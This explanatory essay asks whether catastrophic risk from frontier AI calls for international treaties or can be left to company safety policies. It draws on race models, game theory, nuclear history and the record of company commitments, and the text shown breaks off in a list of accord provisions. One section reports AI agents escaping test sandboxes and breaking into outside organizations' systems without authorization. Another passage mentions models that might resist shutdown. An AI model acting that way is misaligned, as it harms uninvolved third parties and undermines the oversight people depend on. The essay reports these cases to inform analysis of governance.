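# Does extreme danger from advanced AI require international cooperation, or can companies manage it?

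## What exactly is claimed, and by whom?

AI governance is the study of who should set limits on artificial intelligence and who should enforce them. Most of it concerns fairly ordinary harms, such as privacy violations or faulty medical software, which affect some people and which courts and regulators can partly repair. A smaller part concerns harm on the scale of a nuclear war or an engineered plague. The worry there is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them, and about what those companies are trying to build next, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all of it.

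A number of scientists, politicians and company heads believe that no company can manage extreme danger from advanced AI, and that governments will have to do so together, roughly as they have tried to with nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). This position is a series of linked claims, and plenty of people accept some and reject others.

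### The argument, step by step

1. The harm would fall on everyone, including people in countries that had no part in building the system.
2. Any one of several developers could cause it.
3. No company can bind its rivals.
4. A state can bind its own companies, but not another state's.
5. So preventing the harm requires agreement between states.

Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, defends the two middle steps in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026). He writes that a company with a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind them, and that American guardrails that China and Europe do not share would be "symbolic at best." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that even a company that sincerely wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards, because nobody outside the company enforces the promise. Its rivals then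 have little reason to slow down in return.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the argument as written. The first four steps establish that no single company or state can guarantee safety. But every developer might still be careful, or every relevant state might pass a decent law of its own accord, and then nobody would need a treaty. The argument also needs the premise that at least one developer or state will go ahead if nothing binds them. Bengio treats this premise as a prediction about behavior, not a certainty. In the same speech, Bengio called the race among companies "the product of choices" and said that firms which claim they would slow down if they could are able to, but that "we shouldn't count on it." Much of the dispute is about whether we can count on firms to slow down.

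### Who would act

Company-level action is anything a developer does by its own choice, alone or with other firms, such as testing, safety policies, pledges and voluntary pauses. National regulation means binding rules that one state, or the European Union, sets and enforces within its jurisdiction. International agreement covers commitments between states, from political declarations to binding treaties. A government can pursue all three at once, and most people who want a treaty also want the other two.

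An enforceable agreement also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping their word. The usual model is nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. For AI, the nearest equivalent to nuclear material is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which is a rough measure of its capability. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should count compute and cap it, first under national law and later by international agreement.

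"International cooperation" can mean very different things. At the mild end, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Bengio wants licensing like that in medicine and aviation. Andrea Miotti wants a ban, as he argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). All of them can say that the danger requires international cooperation, but a government would give up almost nothing by sharing an incident log, while under a ban it might give up the most valuable technology in the world, so an argument that justifies the log may not justify the ban.

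### What the danger is

The danger comes in different kinds too, and the argument does not work equally well for all of them.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, for example in making biological weapons. Step 2, that one developer is enough, matters most here. A terrorist group needs only one capable model with weak protections, even if every other model refuses to help. Open-weight models make this worse because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so the developer cannot recall a release that turns out to be dangerous. But the harm from misuse is not always global. A cyberattack on one country's hospitals would mostly harm that country. The premise that everyone suffers holds only for the worst cases, such as a contagious engineered pathogen.

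Loss of control is when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Here the argument depends mainly on step 1, since a system that nobody can stop would endanger its makers along with everybody else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has become one of the most pessimistic groups in the field. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

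If a race to AGI is dangerous even for its winner, the need for a treaty is less obvious, because a government that truly believed this would hold back without one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the danger gives the leading nations a strong incentive to cooperate once they understand it. The subtitle of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and suggests that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. But that incentive depends on how governments judge the risk, and they disagree about how large it is. A government that puts it at 1% may well accept it for a big enough prize, even though the danger extends to everyone else.

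Another danger is war or coercion between states. One government might use AI to overpower another, or attack a rival first to stop it from gaining that ability. Aguirre expects that major powers will not "sit idly by" while an adversary builds something that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. Careful companies can do little about this danger, because it comes from what states do with the technology. The argument here rests almost entirely on step 4, that no state can bind another. States have traditionally addressed such dangers through arms control, meaning agreed limits between them on making, holding, testing or using weapons. The claim that everyone suffers is weakest here, since a government may reasonably expect the harm to fall on somebody else.

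Bengio's own list also includes misuse and loss of control, but it has concentration of power where this one has war. The two risks overlap when a state gathers power and uses it against its neighbors. But a company or a government could also use that power against people in its own country, and a treaty among governments is not an obvious remedy for that. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the case for a ban at least a partial reply, which is that the proposed treaty would forbid governments to build superintelligence as well.

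### How much is being claimed

The strong version of the argument is that what companies do is worthless, and the weak version is that it is useful but insufficient. The five steps support only the weak version. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 9.6%. If one of the five becomes perfectly safe, that chance drops to about 7.8%, which is a real improvement but still too high.

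Calling the companies' efforts worthless requires a further claim, either that caution at one firm makes matters worse elsewhere, for example by handing customers and talent to a more reckless rival, or that safety work mainly helps a company ship the next model sooner. Bengio comes close to this in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at the frontier firms, where he writes that the companies' safety efforts "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race" and sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping models. But "not sufficiently" fits the weaker claim, and he grants that there are real reasons to stay. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) complains that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, which makes little sense as a complaint if safety work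 is useless. Fauchet does not trust the industry to police itself, but still wants the companies to agree on limits first and then take them to governments.

The weak version also has support inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised that the company would slow down as much as safety requires and added that the risks are "ultimately bigger than any one company," ABC News reported. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more cautiously that some hazards are difficult for a single actor to manage and that coordination may help without identical rules everywhere. The weak version is therefore the one worth testing, since the strong one is easy to refute and refuting it settles very little.

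An international agreement could be necessary for safety without being sufficient. The signatories might cheat, the one country that matters might stay out, or everybody might comply with a rule that limits the wrong thing. And if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a treaty can allow time for the research but cannot replace it.

Whether an international agreement is achievable is a separate question from whether it is necessary, since safety may require an agreement that never comes. Some people wrongly conclude that a treaty cannot be necessary because the great powers will never sign one, and others wrongly conclude that the great powers will eventually sign one because it is necessary.

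### Where the argument comes from

The argument for international cooperation is older than AI. In June 1945, weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, wrote a secret report for their government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) concluded that protection against the bomb "can only come from the political organization of the world," because the scientists expected the alternatives to fail. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, since the basic physics was common knowledge. Monopolizing uranium would not work because the Soviet Union, with about a fifth of the world's land, would very probably find large deposits of its own. Building a bigger stockpile than everyone else would not stop a surprise attack, and might tempt a frightened rival into launching one. The scientists also insisted that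 "no paper agreement can be sufficient" without working controls.

Franck and colleagues did allow one effective alternative, scattering America's industry and the population of its big cities across the country. So "only" meant, in practice, that every other option was much worse. It is sensible to read the word the same way in the AI debate.

The public campaign followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported that 515 scientists at Harvard and MIT called for "international cooperation of an unprecedented kind" in November 1945. A year later, a committee under Albert Einstein made six claims, printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946): bombs were now cheap and plentiful, there was no defense against them, other nations could rediscover the secrets, preparing for atomic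 war was futile, any war would lead to the bombs being used and destroy civilization, and there was "no solution" except international control and eventually the end of war. Einstein (1947) shortened this to "there is no secret and there is no defense" in a fundraising letter.

The American proposal for such control, the Baruch Plan, failed within a year, yet civilization has survived. The committee may have been overconfident about what was necessary, or the world may have been lucky.

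The atomic scientists didn't need to discuss companies, because the American government owned the bomb from the start and their argument could begin with states. The question of what a company can do arose when private firms set out to build AGI, and OpenAI began as one answer to it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. By November, according to correspondence that OpenAI later published, the plan included bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

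This was a very pure form of company-level action. The reasoning was that if someone was bound to build advanced AI, it should be a company with better motives, but this placed no constraints on Google. Altman seems to have seen that rules would also have to come from elsewhere, since another email, in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, mentions a letter on regulation that he proposed to hold back until the new lab was under way.

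OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA." Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority that could inspect its systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would start by adopting such measures voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Projects below the threshold would need no licenses or audits. The three also suggested that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. They did not propose stopping the development of superintelligence, because they thought that would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

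In the same year the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as Aguirre points out. Supporters of a treaty often cite it, but signatories agreed only that the danger is grave, which is roughly step 1, and could consistently think that companies would handle it. Both texts show what industry leaders were willing to sign in 2023, and the companies have since made other proposals.

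### Who disagrees, and with which step

Some people think the danger is overstated, and so reject the first step of the argument. President Trump, for example, has called fears about AI a "hoax." Others accept the danger but think a national lead is safer than a treaty, which may restrain only those who comply with it. Trump also favored a national lead when he told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" global regulation and would stay ahead of China. A third group would rely on national law, arguing that the leading developers and the makers of their chips are in so few countries that one or two governments can regulate nearly all of them. Some people believe that company standards can suffice. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company and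 police each other through it, which would give companies a way to bind their rivals.

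## Why might careful companies be unable to prevent a disaster?

A company that builds frontier AI sooner keeps the extra profit, but it would bear only a small part of the cost of a worldwide disaster. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders, such as a factory's pollution of a river, an externality. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion can release a model a few months earlier by skipping some tests. The head start is worth $10 billion to the company, but skipping the tests adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and $100 trillion of other people's wealth. The company's own expected loss is $1 billion, so it skips the tests even if its managers have estimated the risk correctly. The expected loss to everyone else is $100 billion.

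A monopolist would have this incentive too. Competition adds another, because a company that waits may lose the lead to a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two incentives in a model of three companies, each of which decides how much computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A disaster at any of them wipes out all three. Otherwise, they compete for commercial leadership, and a company that arrives earlier has better odds of winning it.

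Gan then calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) before a company will accept it. If a rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. A racing company requires 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arises because each company ignores the harm a disaster would do to the other two, and 7.5 comes from the competition for the lead.

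These numbers can't show that real companies race, because Gan assumes a racing speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, then works out how strong the competition must be to produce that speed. If the assumed chance is 25% instead, competition for the lead explains on average 44% of the extra risk from racing, rather than 65%. In both cases the companies would be better off under a common rule, which is set without counting losses to the public.

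### One careless developer

The earlier figure of 9.6% for five developers, each with an independent 2% yearly risk of causing a disaster, is 1 − 0.98^5. If four of them become more careful, the total also depends on how the fifth responds:

| Each of four developers | The fifth developer | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 10.7% |
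| 2% | 10% | 17.0% |

If four developers cut their risk by 90% while the fifth becomes reckless, the world ends up slightly worse off than when all five were mediocre. The two situations are equally dangerous when the fifth developer's risk is about 8.9%.

If the fifth developer was going to be reckless anyway, the other four's caution has still cut the total risk from 17.0% to 10.7% (last row), a worthwhile reduction. Their caution backfires only if it made the fifth reckless. In Gan's model, restraint may or may not have that effect. In an even race among five companies, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up unless the prize for leading is more than 15 times what each company is worth without it. With three companies, the threshold is only three times.

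The number of developers also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects can have had the money to reach the frontier, but they become more worrying as the cost of a given capability falls.

### Two versions of the race

Whether promises can fix this depends on what each company wants most. Suppose companies A and B can each hold back or race. The numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, with A's first.

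| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner has a fair chance of destroying itself:

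| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A now prefers to do whatever company B does, whether that is holding back or racing. Both companies holding back is a stable outcome, and so is both racing, so their problem is whether they can trust each other to hold back.

Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement. Even if A and B could see everything the other did, both would still want to race. A penalty of 2 for racing would change that, because racing alone would then bring 2 and racing together −1, in each case less than holding back would. An assurance game mainly requires verification, because each side has a reason to hold back once it sees the other doing so.

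The verification also doesn't have to be perfect. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, A expects 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above one half. If mutual restraint were worth 6 instead of 3, A should hold back whenever p is above one fifth. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this argument about states racing to superintelligence. It calls their situation a trust dilemma (another name for an assurance game) and concludes that checks could be "far from perfect" because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint.

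Both players will hold back only if each fears its own victory. If A does but B thinks the danger is exaggerated, B races regardless, and A's best reply is to race too.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between two powers as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides, so its assumptions guarantee that racing is the better choice. The paper defends this by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of one's own AI is a prospective one. Governments may think this way now, but a serious accident could change their minds.

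Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes restraint less likely. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that if countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, each large emitter has reason to stay below it provided that the others do. If they don't know, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma, and in experiments people then seldom cooperate. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become uncontrollable, so even governments that accept the danger may each think that one more step is safe.

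### The same problem between governments

The same tables apply if A and B are governments. Within a country, a legislature can make the companies' prisoner's dilemma safer by penalizing those that race. But Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that while states can coerce citizens and corporations, there is no world government to coerce states. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, so that each party finds it worthwhile to comply given what the others will do if it cheats.

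Barrett is more hopeful about agreements between two countries than among many. If two neighbors agree to clean up a shared lake and one cheats, the other has good reason to start polluting again, and that threat can keep both to the agreement. When many countries share the problem, those that comply would mostly hurt themselves by abandoning the agreement over a single defector, so nobody believes they would do it.

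This is mildly good news for AI, since the leading developers are in very few countries. But the threat to resume racing only deters a government if its rival could still catch up, so it wouldn't deter one that had secretly gained a decisive lead.

Governments might also agree to a trade in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes such a pact. It can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the prize for leading is large, whether it holds depends on how far ahead the leader is.

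### What the race models add

The payoff tables treat caution as all or nothing, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats it as a matter of degree. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

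Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice, and the chance of disaster there is 1 − µ/(en).

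When µ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero with two teams and 60% with five. The risk also disappears if µ is at least en, the enmity multiplied by the number of teams, because skill then matters so much that no team cuts corners. The danger of a race therefore depends on how much ground a team gains by skipping precautions, which Armstrong and colleagues think depends largely on the technology.

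They also found that disaster becomes more likely when teams know how capable they are. For two hostile teams with µ = 1, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. Gan, by contrast, finds that if every company immediately published all its capability research, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan's companies receive the discoveries themselves, so none can get ahead, whereas the teams in the older model learn only who is winning. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and it would help anyone who wanted to misuse the results.

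*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Their knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and the technology is safe at the highest. Before reaching that level, a state can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

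Even so, research that makes the technology safer can make a disaster more likely by encouraging states to use more powerful versions. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version while its risk is above about 20% per attempt. If the risk drops below about 17%, both states use it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall danger. Once both states are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the danger, and bitter enemies reach that point sooner.

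This doesn't mean that safety research is generally harmful. Gan finds a weaker version of the effect. If all three companies put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, they race faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a state slightly behind may be more dangerous than one that is level. A state far behind gives up, and a level one can hope to win while being careful, but a state slightly behind may gamble. This happens only when enmity is high, because otherwise losing is tolerable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behavior in people. Participants who lagged in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and participants generally responded to their opponent's earlier moves. This is only modest support, because they had far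 less at stake than a government or a chief executive would.

All these models assume that the race has a finish line and a large prize for crossing it first. This assumption fits a weapon, or a superintelligence that gives its owner a decisive advantage. It fits less well if AI is a general-purpose technology from which many companies profit at once. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race for this reason. If the prize for being first is small, much of the pressure to cut corners goes away.

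### Which dangers need everyone

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it, which tempts each country to leave the work to others. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* distinguishes five types of global public good, which helps to sort out who must cooperate. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces these types and partly applies them to AI. The last column below extends the comparison to the dangers discussed here.

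| Type | What supply depends on | Barrett's example | Similar problem in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by anyone | Asteroid defense | Discovering how to make a powerful system safe |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort by anyone | Disease eradication | Keeping a model that could help make a pathogen away from terrorists |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Climate change mitigation | Reducing the combined accident risk of many developers |
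| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Bans on nuclear testing | Not building superintelligence, or not using AI to overpower rivals |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers | A common format for reporting incidents |

Enforcement is usually easy when the problem is one of coordination or when a single best effort is enough. A country that adopts the common reporting format has no reason to cheat on it. One company or government can solve a technical safety problem for everybody, although others must still use the solution. Mutual restraint is harder to enforce because each country gains by breaking it while the others comply. The five-developer example is a case of aggregate effort, since the four careful developers reduced the total risk. Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one badly protected model is enough to allow it.

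Barrett calls defense against bioterrorism a weakest-link good, so he expects countries to underspend on prevention and spend more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A country can therefore still do something useful on its own when prevention fails elsewhere. It is hard to think of an equivalent measure against a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

Favorable incentives don't guarantee success either. Barrett argues that eradicating smallpox mainly required countries to coordinate, and that eradication returned about 459 times what it cost. The eradication effort still almost failed for lack of money.

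In a review of Barrett's book, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) objects that it stretches the public goods framework to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, even though many people don't want those bans. The same caution applies to a ban on superintelligence. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but the ban is a public good only for those who think it prevents more harm than it causes, so a government that disagrees isn't free-riding when it stays out.

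### When self-interest might be enough

Company heads have a reason to be careful because they don't want to die. That fear works best when the main threat to a developer is its own carelessness. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this situation as a race in which a developer is more likely to suffer a setback the more often it skips precautions. If that risk is high enough and the developer knows it, caution is in its own interest even without a treaty.

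One company's caution reduces the risk much less when the danger is shared. In Gan's model, a company that almost stops its capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 57%, because its two rivals slow down somewhat but continue their research. If all three almost stopped, the chance would fall to 6%. Stafford and colleagues find that states can keep racing even if a disaster would harm only the state that causes it, because losing the race would also harm them.

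Liability is the standard remedy for an externality because it makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. It should work reasonably well for harms the company can afford to pay for, such as a cyberattack that shuts down some hospitals, but it works badly for the largest harms. In the example of the $1 trillion company, a court could collect at most $1 trillion of the $100 trillion in damage. The company would already lose that $1 trillion in the disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no additional reason to be careful.

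Customers might punish careless companies before a disaster happens. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that divide a market according to their speed, where one that ignores safety earns nothing if others find out. Suppose that ignoring safety doubles a developer's speed. Against one careful rival, it then gets two thirds of the market instead of half, so ignoring safety is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%, even before counting the money saved on precautions. Customers can therefore deter carelessness where failures are frequent and visible, as with a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but not where the first visible failure is the catastrophe or where the danger comes from a model that the company uses internally and has never sold.

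A more ambitious reply is that a safety-minded leader can start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can take precautions and still compete, which leads rivals to adopt them to keep their customers, staff and reputation. Whether companies have behaved this way is an empirical question, but it is possible in theory. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all competitors know one another's capabilities, a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions because nobody can overtake it by being reckless. For a race to the top to work, the precautions must also cause little delay and be easy for outsiders to recognize.

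Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which counts against trying to lead by slowing down. The result counts much less against leading by inventing safer methods, because the companies in Gan's model can't choose how much safety research to do or copy better methods from each other. If a careful company discovers a method that makes everyone's models safer without slowing anyone down, its rivals have good reason to use it. There is still the risk, identified by Stafford and colleagues, that a half-working method leads someone to deploy a system they would otherwise have left alone.

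Finally, the risks at different companies are not independent, although the 9.6% figure assumed they were. If all five developers used a training method with the same hidden flaw, they might all fail in the same circumstances, and the chance of at least one disaster would be close to 2%. That is lower than 9.6%, but it would stay at 2% even if four developers repaired the flaw, as long as the fifth ignored it. However, a single company could find the repair for all of them, and the fifth would have little reason to refuse it unless the repair slowed its work.

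## Have the AI companies' own safety commitments held?

If companies can manage extreme danger by themselves, they should keep their safety promises even when doing so becomes hard. The race models predict instead that a careful company will relax its standards as rivals catch up. The leading AI companies have published safety promises since 2023 and revised them several times, so the prediction can be checked against their record. Promises that are easy to keep are weak evidence either way, because a reckless company would keep them too.

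### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a company's written plan for what it will do if its models become dangerous. It starts with a capability threshold, such as the ability to give someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. The company then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, or if the company can't rule it out, the policy requires safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better security against theft of the trained parameters.

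Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The company therefore sets the standards for its own models, judges whether they meet them, and can change them. That judgment matters a lot because a test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. When an ability doesn't appear in a test, the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out.

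Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

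### What happened to the promises

Most signatories kept their promise to publish safety policies, though some were late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies by the end of 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had a draft ready for the Paris summit. It said it would finish the policy within three months but took about six.

Companies have also added safeguards when their policies required it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed its policy's threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. OpenAI did much the same two months later with an agent for ChatGPT. These precautions cost money and presumably annoyed some legitimate users, but neither company had to give up a product.

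The expensive promise is the one to stop, and here the companies have retreated:

| Company | Early promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | October 2024: may lower safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without them. February 2026: drops the general promise to pause |
| OpenAI | 2023: release no model whose risk, after safeguards, is above "medium" | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
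| Google DeepMind | 2024: put thresholds and safeguards into effect by early 2025 | February 2025: following the policy may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

By April 2025, all three had made their safeguards conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI said that before loosening its safeguards it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic went further in 2026. Its new policy is to delay a dangerous model if it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant, but this does not cover the case where it is level or behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors continued.

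Kaplan's reason is the same as step 3 of the argument for international cooperation, that no company can bind its rivals. He gives it even though his company set out to prove that caution and success can go together. The reason is slightly overstated, because one company's caution still lowers the total risk somewhat.

A conditional promise can still be useful, because in an assurance game each side needs to hear the other say "I will hold back if you do." But these clauses mostly describe when a company may loosen its safeguards because a rival has been careless, so the least careful company can end up setting the standard for everyone. Anthropic's 2026 version comes closest to a promise to hold back if others do, since it separately lists the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take together.

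There have also been smaller lapses. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team the next year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google disputed. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders about a week before it first had to meet the standard.

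Some revisions made the policies stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and widened its treatment of models that might resist being shut down. Policies written in 2023 were partly guesswork, and companies should correct them, but an outsider can't easily tell a correction from a retreat. Timing is some evidence, and it makes Anthropic's change to its security standard look like a retreat.

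Independent scorecards have given the companies mediocre marks. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) checked sixteen companies against an earlier set of voluntary commitments, arranged by the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about half, and the average for protecting model parameters from theft was 17%. They graded what companies had disclosed, so a firm with excellent security would score badly if it kept its measures secret. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Anthony Aguirre co-founded, published grades for eight developers. None did better than a C+ overall or a D on existential safety. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it is not neutral, although a panel of outside experts assigned the grades.

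### When AI agents left their test environments

In 2026 several companies failed at the more basic task of containing their models during tests. Developers test AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, in closed-off environments called sandboxes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a sandbox and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached beyond their test environments.

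An agent that breaks into somebody else's computer is far less dangerous than a superintelligence that nobody can stop. But if a company can't reliably contain a model during a test, it is hard to be confident about its plans for a much more capable one. The owners of the outside systems had never agreed to take part in the experiment, so this is also a small example of harm to people who had no say. The failures involved Anthropic, one of the most vocal advocates of caution, so the problem isn't limited to reckless companies.

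The companies deserve credit for disclosing the incidents, but how well they listened to their own staff beforehand is less clear. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI's next step is probably the best evidence in favor of company-level action. In September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost," according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In the simplest race models, a company always puts its lead first, so it would have carried on. Still, the pause came after the escape, which a safety policy is supposed to prevent. A pause for repairs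 is also much easier to justify to investors than one with no obvious end.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fits on a page. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of any company training and deploying frontier models:

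1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again.
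4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

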